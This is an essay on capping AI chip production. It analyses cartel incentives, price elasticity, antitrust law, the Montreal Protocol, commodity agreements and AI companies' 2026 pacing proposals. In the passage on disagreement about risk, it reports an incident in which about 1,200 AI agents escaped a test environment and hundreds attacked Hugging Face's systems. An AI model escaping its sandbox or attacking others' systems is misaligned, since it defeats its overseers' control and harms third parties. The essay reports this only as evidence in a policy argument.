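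In a cartel that has set its most profitable quota, the fall in price caused by cheating cannot cost the cheat more than it earns from the extra output. In the metal example, all ten producers together lose only slightly more from the sixth tonne than the cheat earns on it, and the cheat bears a tenth of that loss. The harm from AI has no such limit, and could be so many times the value of the chips that even the cheat's share of it would exceed the cheat's gain.

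If one of *n* countries overproduces, it gains *g* and does harm *h* to every country, including itself. Overproduction hurts the group if *nh* is more than *g*, but a country restrains itself only if *h* is more than *g*. With a gain of 10, three countries need some form of enforcement when the harm to each is between 3.3 and 10. For six countries, the range is 1.7 to 10.

The example also assumes that each country's extra chips add the same harm whatever the others do. That may be wrong, since one uncontrolled system could be enough to harm everyone. Suppose the first country to overproduce harms all three by 12 each, and further overproduction adds no harm. A country that trusted the others would then comply, because overproducing would gain it 10 but lose it 12. If it expected another country to cheat, it would overproduce too, because it would suffer the harm anyway and could still gain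 the 10. Scher and colleagues attribute similar reasoning to Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race to build superintelligence because it would go ahead without him. If this version is right, members would mainly need assurance that the others were complying, which reliable inspections would provide.

### How much members must agree about the risk

Each government would estimate the harm for itself. Suppose a disaster would do a country 4,000 units of harm. Extra chips that raise its probability by 0.1 percentage points then add 4 units of expected harm, and chips that raise it by 0.25 points add 10. Two governments whose estimates differed by those 0.15 points would behave in opposite ways, and no available evidence could show which was right.

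Actual disagreement is much wider. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Accidents may change some minds. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is good evidence that developers can lose control of current systems, but much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

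In the three-country example, a government that puts the harm below 3.3 would rather everyone overproduced than nobody did, so it has no reason to join unless someone pays it. Suppose the first country puts the harm from each violation at 12, the second at 4 and the third at 1. The first will restrain itself whatever the others do. The second will sign, but it needs monitoring. The third expects to gain 9 by overproducing, and the first would pay up to 12 to stop it, so they could agree on a payment between 9 and 12. However, a fund to pay sceptical governments would give every government a reason to sound sceptical, much as capacity-based quotas reward Iraq for claiming more capacity.

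Members of a price cartel don't need to share a belief of this kind. Oil exporters may disagree about climate policy, wars and the future of their industry, but they all prefer a higher price. Some may also stay for the diplomatic standing that membership brings, as Colgan argues of OPEC. A cartel's success is also easy to see, because its members receive the money every month. If a safety cap succeeds, the disaster does not happen, and a government that had doubted the risk could take that as proof that it was right.

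### How far prices would rise

Buyers will compete for scarce chips whatever the reason for the scarcity. If the elasticity of demand, *e*, is constant, cutting output to a fraction *q* of its old level (0.7 for a 30% cut) multiplies the price by *q*<sup>−1/*e*</sup> and revenue by *q*<sup>1 − 1/*e*</sup>.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026) value an H100 at $30,000 in *AI Cap-and-Trade*. Suppose a seller has costs of $15,000 a chip and sold 100 chips before the cut.

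| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New price of a chip | $61,200 | $35,900 |
| Change in revenue | +43% | −16% |
| Extra earned on the 70 chips still sold | $2.19 million | $0.41 million |
| Profit lost on the 30 chips not sold | $0.45 million | $0.45 million |
| Change in total profit | +116% | −3% |

The right-hand column fits the view of Sastry and colleagues that a cap would probably lower chipmakers' profits. With an elasticity of 2, a monopolist earns most by charging twice its cost, so this seller was already charging the most profitable price. A monopolist facing an elasticity of 0.5 would already have raised its price, so an elasticity that low is plausible only where competition, long-term relationships or fear of regulators holds the price down.

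The price elasticity of demand for accelerators is uncertain and probably changes over time. A company with a half-finished data centre can't easily do without chips, but in later years it can cancel projects or keep old hardware running. Recent experience with ordinary memory suggests that buyers have little flexibility at first. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026) reports a complaint by buyers that prices rose 697% in 18 months while the three main producers barely expanded. Demand was also growing quickly, so the price rise can't be used to estimate elasticity.

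Growing demand matters because governments might freeze output instead of cutting it. If buyers came to want twice as many chips at each price during a freeze, the price would rise fourfold with an elasticity of 0.5 and by 41% with an elasticity of 2. Chipmakers' revenue would rise in both cases, but with the higher elasticity it would have risen more if they had doubled output at the old price.

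Higher prices also make cheating more tempting. With an elasticity of 0.5, the margin on a chip roughly triples, from $15,000 to about $46,200. If the gain of 10 in the three-country example was profit at the old price, it becomes about 31 under the cap. A country that estimated its own share of the harm at 12 needed no policing before, but would now want to overproduce.

### Who would collect the scarcity rent

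At the lower elasticity, buyers pay an extra $31,200 for each chip. If governments limited the number of processors and gave TSMC the permits free, TSMC could charge Nvidia more, because Nvidia has no other source for most of its supply. TSMC might keep its price down to preserve its customers' goodwill, in which case Nvidia could raise its own price. If Nvidia also kept its price down, the cloud companies that obtained chips could rent them out at the scarcity price. A limit on HBM would shift much of the extra revenue to the memory makers.

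Governments could collect it themselves by selling permits. In a competitive auction, a company that expected to sell each chip for $61,200 and would accept as little as $30,000 would bid up to $31,200 for a permit. But auctions work badly with few bidders, and Taiwan's government would sell nearly all its leading-edge permits to TSMC. A fixed fee on each chip would be simpler, although officials would have to guess the right amount and revise it as demand changed.

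Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable allowances for the computation AI companies use, drawing on systems that limit pollution. Regulators in the European Union, China, California and South Korea give away many emission allowances so that companies do not move to places with laxer rules. One method, grandfathering, gives each company allowances for a fixed fraction of its past emissions. Under a 30% cut in chip output, it would give each producer allowances for 70% of its baseline output. The more common method, benchmarking, ties allowances to a company's current output and an efficiency standard. That would make little sense for a chip cap, because companies could earn more allowances by making more chips.

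If demand were inelastic, governments could win producers' consent by giving them a small share of the permits for free. With an elasticity of 0.5, the seller in the table loses $0.45 million on unsold chips, while the permits are worth $2.19 million, so governments could give it about a fifth of the permits, sell the rest and leave its profit unchanged. With an elasticity of 2, the seller would be slightly worse off even if it received every permit free, and governments would need another source of money to cover the remaining loss.

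Companies that agreed to the cap because they profited from it would have a reason to defend it after the danger had passed, and to oppose new fabs that might lower the price. Critics would also find it hard to tell a safety agreement from a cartel. American officials are already suspicious of AI developers, several of which have sought a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two American competition authorities, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

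### Why chipmakers could not agree on a cap themselves

Competition law in the United States, the European Union and many other places forbids competitors to agree on prices or output. In 2005 the memory maker Samsung agreed to plead guilty to fixing the price of DRAM between April 1999 and June 2002, and to pay a fine of $300 million, then the second-largest criminal antitrust fine in American history. According to the charge set out in the Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005), Samsung and its competitors met to agree on prices for particular computer makers, including Dell, Apple and IBM, and quoted those prices to them. They then exchanged sales figures to check that everyone had kept to the agreement.

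Hynix, now SK Hynix, paid a fine of $185 million, and Germany's Infineon paid $160 million. Japan's Elpida agreed to pay $84 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Japanese Company Agrees To Plead Guilty To Participating In Dram Price-Fixing Conspiracy* (2006). The Department later announced that four Infineon executives had served four to six months in prison and that three Samsung executives had agreed to terms of seven or eight months. The European Commission fined nine companies a total of €331 million in 2010. Jackson and Hogg (2025) note in *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, an OECD paper, that Micron escaped a European fine by reporting the cartel. Micron now makes nearly all HBM together with Samsung and SK Hynix, which both pleaded guilty.

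A safety motive would be a weak defence in American courts. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument, ruling that companies cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. That case was about prices, but an agreement to make fewer chips would meet the same objection because it would raise the price of chips.

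Competitors may cut output at the same time as long as each decides alone. In 2022 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over simultaneous production cuts by Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Antitrust Allegations In DRAM Pricing Case* explains that the suit failed because the buyers had not shown that the companies agreed to the cuts beforehand. In November 2026, however, Judge Noël Wise let a new suit against the same three companies proceed. The buyers in that suit say, but have not yet proved, that the companies conspired to restrict the supply of ordinary DRAM from late 2022.

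Wise's reasoning, as LitNews describes it, would worry a chipmaker that wanted to slow down for safety. She accepted that a shift towards HBM proved little, because HBM was more profitable and each company had its own reason to make more of it. She gave weight to moves that seemed to make no commercial sense for a company acting alone, such as delaying new plants and failing to expand despite record prices. She also found it suspicious that all three companies had allegedly begun asking customers nearly identical screening questions in January 2026. Under the precedent she applied, a move suggests a conspiracy if it would be too risky for a reasonable firm without an advance agreement. A voluntary safety cut would carry this risk, because a company that made it alone would lose sales to its competitors. If several companies made such cuts within a few months, buyers could use the sacrifice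 as evidence of a secret deal.

In September 2026 four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, citing the companies' public statements, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Such a suit is easy to file and may fail. Officials have been more open to narrower cooperation. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited AI companies to bring him specific concerns, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. But the model he mentioned, a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyberattacks, covers technical warnings and does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the amount they produce.

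### What a government order changes

A company that obeys a legal limit has not made a deal with its competitors. In 1943 the US Supreme Court upheld a California scheme that kept part of the raisin crop off the market to raise prices. The Court held that Congress had meant the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, to restrict private conduct, not the states. A federal law capping chip output would be even safer from an antitrust challenge, because Congress can make exceptions to its own statutes.

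An order from a foreign government gives less certain protection. American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C in 2005 for fixing prices and limiting exports, and later won a judgment of about $147 million. The companies said Chinese law had required them to coordinate. An appeals court accepted this in 2021 and ordered the case dismissed. TSMC and Samsung would therefore want clear written orders from Taipei and Seoul, because informal advice like Japan's guidance to its memory makers would leave them more exposed.

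Even under a lawful cap, companies could not safely meet to divide the permits. Each would have to lobby its own government, and governments would negotiate the shares. Officials would also have to keep each company's output figures from its competitors, because DRAM makers used that kind of information to police their cartel.

The cap could also weaken price competition. Jackson and Hogg consider collusion less likely at the leading edge of AI hardware, because technology changes quickly and one firm often has most of the market. They think the risk is higher in markets for mature products sold by a few similar firms. Public quotas would make the HBM market more like those. If Samsung could not sell more than its quota, SK Hynix would have little reason to fear losing customers by raising its price, and the two could arrive at high prices without discussing them.

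The government that issues the order still faces the incentives in the three-country example, and may set a generous quota or inspect its own companies lightly.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the main example of governments limiting production worldwide for safety. The treaty covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. The ozone layer, in the upper atmosphere, blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone, and in 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone losses over Antarctica each spring.

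The original Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to cut their production and consumption of the main CFCs to half of their 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments banned CFCs almost completely, from 1996 in industrial countries and from 2010 in developing ones. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty. World production of CFCs has fallen by more than 98%, a far larger reduction than under any oil or tin agreement.

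#### How the limits worked

Negotiators avoided some of the problems that choosing a unit for a chip cap would raise. They gave each chemical a weight based on the damage it does to ozone, with CFC-11, a common foam-making gas, set at 1. CFC-113 had a weight of 0.8, so a tonne of it used up 0.8 tonnes of a country's limit. Nobody can measure the danger from an H100-equivalent the way scientists could measure damage to ozone.

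The treaty limited consumption as well as production, and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Under this definition, a country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 30 consumed 80 tonnes. Importing countries therefore had to meet limits of their own, instead of only paying higher prices caused by exporters' limits.

Members still argued over baselines. The Soviet Union had new CFC plants in its five-year plan, and the negotiators let it add output from plants under construction to its 1986 baseline, within limits. China could cite this concession to argue that a chip baseline should include planned fabs.

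In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave CFC producers free allowances that matched their 1986 output. Scarcity would have given them a windfall, so Congress imposed a tax, which began at $1.37 a pound in 1990 and rose afterwards. Higher prices also led to the same kind of black market that limits for profit create. In the mid-1990s, smugglers brought large quantities of CFCs into the United States, partly from countries where production was still legal.

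#### Why states joined and mostly complied

For the United States, the harm from its own emissions was larger than the cost of stopping them. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites 1988 EPA estimates that put the American cost of the treaty's original limits at $21 billion and the benefit to Americans at almost $3.6 trillion, mainly from fewer deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefit would have been nearly $1.4 trillion. These figures cover many decades and depend heavily on the value the agency placed on a life. But the estimated benefit of acting alone was about 65 times the cost, so the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were far off. In the three-country example, the United States would be a government that puts its own share of the harm far above 10.

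Governments fearful of AI might make a similar calculation, but they would have weaker evidence for it. Scientists had measured the ozone loss, and in 1988 an international panel firmly linked it to CFCs, whereas the harm from more AI chips is a forecast. The benefit governments would give up is also much larger, relative to the economy, than the benefit of CFCs was.

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, just as a few companies make most leading-edge chips. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont opposed regulation for years, but it accepted the idea of international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, whereas accelerators are most of Nvidia's business.

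Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. They stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993, and later banned imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), argues that these restrictions were central to the treaty's success. Once enough countries had joined, a country that stayed outside lost markets and supplies, so joining became the better choice even for a government that cared little about ozone. South Korea, an exporter of cars and appliances, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not sign because it is not a UN member, but it followed the treaty's limits to avoid the trade bans. This is a useful precedent for a chip cap, because Taiwan's compliance would matter more than whether it signed.

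A coalition that controlled leading-edge chips could make exclusion painful too, though less so for China. A country outside the agreement could also sell AI services over the internet, which would be much harder for customs officers to stop than shipments of refrigerators.

China and India would not join the ozone treaty without financial help. In 1990 the industrial countries agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching away from CFCs. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also received ten more years to comply. The fund has since received more than $4 billion. Compensation for a chip cap would have to be far larger, since TSMC's planned spending on American fabs alone is many times that amount. The countries with the most to lose, such as Taiwan and South Korea, are also rich, so taxpayers elsewhere would be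 reluctant to compensate them.

#### The CFC-11 violation

In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an American atmospheric scientist, and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only half as fast as it had before 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Someone had most likely started making CFC-11 again, at least two years after the worldwide ban. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese factories that admitted using it to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternative.

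Measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced roughly half of the increase, or somewhat more, to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

The case shows how a government can sign an agreement and still fail to control small producers on its own territory. Leading-edge fabs are far too large and expensive to escape control that way. But CFC-11 spread through the atmosphere worldwide, where other countries could measure it without anyone's permission, and an undeclared accelerator leaves no such trace. The CFC-11 emissions also took about five years to discover. That delay did limited harm to an ozone layer that will need decades to recover, but a secret AI project could finish much faster than that.

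#### Substitutes

Buyers of CFCs wanted cold food and good insulation, and other chemicals could provide both with less damage to the ozone layer. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed the search in 1986. The first replacements were often more expensive, and some still harmed the ozone layer or warmed the climate, so governments later limited them as well. But the replacements worked well enough for consumers to keep their refrigerators. They also gave DuPont a new product to sell, and a ban on CFCs removed that product's cheapest competition.

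AI chips have no safer substitute. People buy accelerators for their computing power, and that same power makes the chips dangerous. A different kind of chip that did the same calculations would carry the same risk, and so would a more efficient algorithm. Under a cap, buyers would have to give up some of the computing power they wanted, and chipmakers would have no replacement to sell them.

The closest thing to a substitute would be an accelerator that could run existing AI systems but not train dangerous new ones. Scher and colleagues want governments to develop tamper-resistant controls inside the chip, so that owners can use more chips for safe purposes with fewer inspections. If such controls worked, Nvidia might profit from replacing older chips as DuPont profited from replacing CFCs. Governments would also need a cap less, because they could restrict dangerous uses directly. Until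 the controls exist and have survived attempts to defeat them, a cap has to limit useful chips along with dangerous ones.

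## Whether buyers would oppose or support a cap

A cap would leave buyers of accelerators with less computing power than they want, but they would not necessarily oppose it. Oil importers mostly fought limits on supply, but tin importers voted on them and coffee importers enforced them.

### Oil importers as opponents

After the 1973 oil embargo, the United States and other importing countries founded the International Energy Agency. Its members must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net imports. Stocks of that size could replace a tenth of a country's imports for about two and a half years, so they protect an importer from a sudden cut but not a lasting one.

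Importers also put political pressure on producers. Members of the US Congress have repeatedly proposed the NOPEC bills, which would let the government sue OPEC's members under antitrust law, but Congress has never passed one. Astakhova and colleagues say US pressure was one cause of the rifts in OPEC+ in late 2026, and describe the United States as a rival producer that exploits the group's divisions.

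The United States does not always side with buyers, however. When oil prices collapsed in spring 2020 and threatened American shale companies, President Trump helped arrange the record production cut. The World Bank's *Set up to fail?* lists the United States among the 23 producers that agreed to it. American interests in chips are similarly mixed, because the country is home to the largest buyers of accelerators and also to Nvidia, Micron and Intel.

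### Tin and coffee importers as members

Consuming countries held half the votes on the International Tin Council, but most of them paid nothing towards its buffer stock until the sixth tin agreement made their contributions compulsory in 1982. When the Council ran out of money in 1985, they did not rescue it.

Importing countries did more under the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, helping to enforce its mandatory export quotas. Most producing countries and almost all the developed countries that bought coffee signed it. Each shipment from a member needed a certificate of origin and, later, stamps that the agreement's secretariat issued only up to the exporter's quota. Customs officers in importing countries turned away members' coffee that lacked valid papers.

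A producer with surplus coffee could therefore sell it openly only to countries outside the agreement, usually at a large discount. Some traders forged papers and brought this cheap coffee back into member countries. Even so, coffee exporters found it harder to exceed their quotas than oil exporters do, because their main customers checked for compliance.

The United States had little commercial reason to help keep coffee expensive. It joined the International Coffee Agreement mainly because it feared that poverty among coffee growers would spread communism in Latin America after the Cuban revolution. The political scientist Robert Bates writes in *Open-Economy Politics* (1997) that large American roasters also supported the agreement, partly because exporters gave them favourable contracts.

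The World Bank credits the quotas with steadying prices despite large swings in production. But by the late 1980s the US government objected to the discounts for non-members and wanted more of the mild coffee that American consumers preferred. Its fear of communism in Latin America had also faded. Producers could not agree on new shares, the members suspended the quotas in July 1989, and coffee prices fell by 40%. The dispute over shares and the loss of American support explain the collapse better than the growth of Vietnam's exports, the cause given in the World Bank's *From cartels to cooperation in agriculture and metals markets*, because Vietnam was still a minor exporter in 1989.

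Commodity agreements did benefit from having consumers as members. The World Bank notes that post-war agreements, which included importers, lasted longer than earlier ones, although the Second World War cut several of the earlier ones short. Some post-war agreements also left behind permanent bodies, such as the International Coffee Organization, that still collect data and bring producers and consumers together. A similar body could keep counting AI chips even if governments abandoned the cap.

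The coffee agreement is the closest precedent for buyers supporting a chip cap, because the United States accepted a higher coffee price for a political reason. Data centres could also check certificates, as customs officers did under the coffee agreement, and refuse any accelerator that lacked one. But American support for the coffee quotas weakened once that political reason had gone, and support for a chip cap could weaken too if governments worried less about AI.

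### Why an AI company might accept a common limit

The main buyers of AI chips are cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which use some themselves and rent out the rest. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from these companies. Governments buy AI chips for research, defence and national AI projects. Many of these buyers want more chips largely because their rivals are getting more.

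Suppose two AI companies compete for a market worth $100 billion a year. Each company's share of the market equals its share of their combined computing power. Computing power costs $1 billion a unit. If each company buys the most profitable amount given what the other buys, both buy 25 units. Each then earns $50 billion, spends $25 billion on computing power and keeps $25 billion.

| Units company A buys | Units company B buys | A's profit ($ billion) | B's profit ($ billion) |
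|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 25 | 18.6 | 46.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

If A cuts its purchases alone, it loses customers to B. If both cut to 10 units, they still split the market equally and each saves $15 billion. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among AI developers, each of which would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

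The companies gain only if the price of computing power stays at $1 billion a unit. If they bid against each other for the 20 units that the cap allows, the price rises to $2.5 billion. Each company then spends $25 billion, as it did before the cap, and its profit is unchanged. The extra $30 billion goes to sellers of computing power, or to governments that sell permits.

The example also assumes that the market stays the same size however much computing power the companies have. But the companies expect more computing power to bring new products and customers. If the cap shrank the market to less than $70 billion, both companies would be worse off than without it, even if they could still buy chips at the old price.

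### How a cap would divide the buyers

Even companies that would welcome a common limit could disagree about who should get the chips. TSMC already has to ration its output. Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* cites a report from early 2026 that the company had refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more AI chips. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, had told investors that its most advanced lines could meet only about a third of demand.

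TSMC relies on its customers' yearly forecasts to divide its capacity, which favours large companies that can plan and commit far ahead. According to Business Standard, it is also considering extra charges for customers who want more than their existing allocation, though TSMC has not confirmed this. If governments capped output and allocated chips according to past purchases, they would make the large companies' advantage permanent.

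A cap would also favor companies that already own many accelerators over those that do not. Suppose a leader has 4 million accelerators and its rival has 1 million. Without a cap, each buys 2 million more in a year, and the leader goes from having four times as many as its rival to having twice as many. If a cap limits each to 500,000 new chips, the leader still has three times as many. The rival would accept the cap only if it received a larger share of the new chips, which the leader would resist.

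Companies that already own chips could profit from scarcity too. In the earlier pricing example, a 30% cut in output raised the price of a chip from $30,000 to $61,200 when demand was inelastic. A cloud company with a million such chips could see their value rise by up to $31 billion, and it could charge its customers more to use them. AI developers that rented the chips would face higher costs, so cloud companies and their largest customers might disagree about the cap even if both worried about AI. But a cloud company that planned to buy another million chips would pay $31 billion extra for them.

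Smaller buyers, such as universities and start-ups, have the least to gain from a cap. They would have to compete for new chips with some of the world's richest companies, and they own few old ones. Governments could reserve some new chips for them at the old price. But a start-up with a reserved chip could make more by renting it to a leading AI developer than by using it, so governments would also have to restrict who used the chips.

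Governments already decide who may buy American chips. A US rule issued on 16 November 2026 requires export licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because the US government considers them likely routes for smuggling chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), new restrictions on overseas data centres exempt systems used by online retailers and social media companies. If governments allocated chips under a cap, companies would have a strong reason to lobby for similar exemptions.

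### What AI companies asked for in 2026

Support for slowing AI development grew quickly in the second half of 2026. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi supports the request but stresses that the signers wanted governments to prepare ways to slow development later, not to slow it immediately.

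Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wanted outside evaluators inside each company, then limits that companies in democratic countries would agree on, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not want companies to stop training models.

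Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. These replies committed the companies to very little. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

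Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei's concern may be genuine, but a leader can also benefit when everyone slows down, as in the example of the two companies with unequal stocks of chips.

On 30 November both companies made more detailed proposals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles:

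- risk assessments;
- testing and auditing;
- evaluators inside AI companies;
- speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors;
- pacing the frontier of AI.

The speed limit would make companies wait before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei suggested a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

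OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI said its pause in training and evaluation in September came at a "real competitive cost".

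These proposals would limit what companies do with models, not how many accelerators chipmakers produce. A company that had to delay training could use its chips to serve customers or do safety research, so it would still have a reason to buy more. An output cap would also limit how many customers the company could serve with its existing models. Support for pacing is therefore weak evidence of support for a chip cap.

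The clearest chip policy that Anthropic has supported is continued limits on China's access to advanced chips, and it describes the existing controls as very successful. Amodei wants Congress to pass the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company can support export controls because they leave its rivals with fewer chips, whereas an output cap would also restrict its own supply.

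### Spending plans and the two governments

The largest buyers are still expanding rapidly. After their first-quarter results, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had combined plans for $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77% more than they spent in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Not all of this money is for accelerators, but much of it is for data centres that need them. A cap could leave some of these buildings half empty.

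Despite their spending, the companies might not oppose a cap that bound all of them. In the example of two competing companies, each spends $25 billion on computing power only because the other does, and both would prefer to spend less. But every data centre the companies finish without a cap gives them another reason to want chips to fill it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has suggested that the industry does not need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta delayed a model on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

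*The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September because he thought the United States had to stay ahead of China. But his administration has discussed AI safety with China and has been willing to restrict particular models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Restricting one dangerous model for a few weeks gives up little of a country's lead, whereas a cap on chips could slow everything its companies do with AI.

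China's public response was hostile as well. Alberto quotes an article in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, that called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance. At a summit in New Delhi that September, Xi Jinping instead promoted a China-led network of open-source AI for developing countries. Such a network could appeal to buyers who expected few chips under a cap.

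Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring China into a mutual agreement. If throttling meant withholding chips or chipmaking machines, it might persuade China to sign, but it would also strengthen China's wish to stop depending on foreign suppliers.

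As a buyer, China already faces a limit that applies only to it and a few other countries. A cap that also bound American companies could therefore be an improvement, especially if China received more foreign chips in return for joining. But American officials would probably see those extra chips as the agreement's main drawback. Amodei also wants to keep export controls while the United States negotiates with China on safety, which would make such an exchange difficult.

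In September, senior officials from the two governments discussed a channel for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. It was still not operating in mid-November, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*. Setting up such a channel is far easier than dividing the world's chip output, so the delay makes an early agreement on a cap look unlikely.

### Voters and buyers outside the AI industry

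In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in early October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) cites the poll and notes that people want a slowdown for many reasons, including lost jobs, cyberattacks and data centres' electricity use.

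The poll gives politicians some reason to consider limits, but people who think AI is moving too fast might still prefer other policies to a chip cap. Chinese leaders may face less public pressure to slow down. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* puts China ahead of the United States in popular support for AI.

People who buy phones and computers have a more direct interest in chip production, because memory makers have moved capacity to HBM and pushed up the price of ordinary memory. Smartphone prices in India rose by an average of 16% in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures cited by Business Standard. Prices of phones under ₹10,000 (a little over $100) rose by about 32%, and shipments of those phones fell by 65% from a year earlier. An executive at the computer maker Asus said memory had grown from 10–15% of a device's total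 cost to nearly 50% in two years. Worldwide PC shipments in the third quarter were 21% lower than a year earlier.

A cap on accelerators or HBM would probably help these buyers. Suppose each accelerator has 200 gigabytes of HBM, and each gigabyte takes as much wafer capacity as three gigabytes of ordinary memory. If memory makers supplied HBM for a million fewer accelerators, they could make 600 million gigabytes of ordinary memory instead, enough for 75 million phones with 8 gigabytes each. TSMC would also have more capacity for phone processors.

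The cap's design would matter a great deal to phone makers. A limit on all leading-edge wafers would make them compete with Nvidia for a smaller supply, which could raise the price of their processors. Even a limit on accelerators alone could hurt them later if chipmakers responded by building fewer fabs.

Other buyers outside the AI industry would lose in any case. Hospitals, weather services and university laboratories use accelerators for research and forecasting, and many businesses pay for AI services whose prices would rise. Phone makers are large enough to lobby for a cap that helped them, but some have conflicting interests. Samsung, for example, sells phones that would cost less to make, but it also sells the HBM that the cap would restrict.
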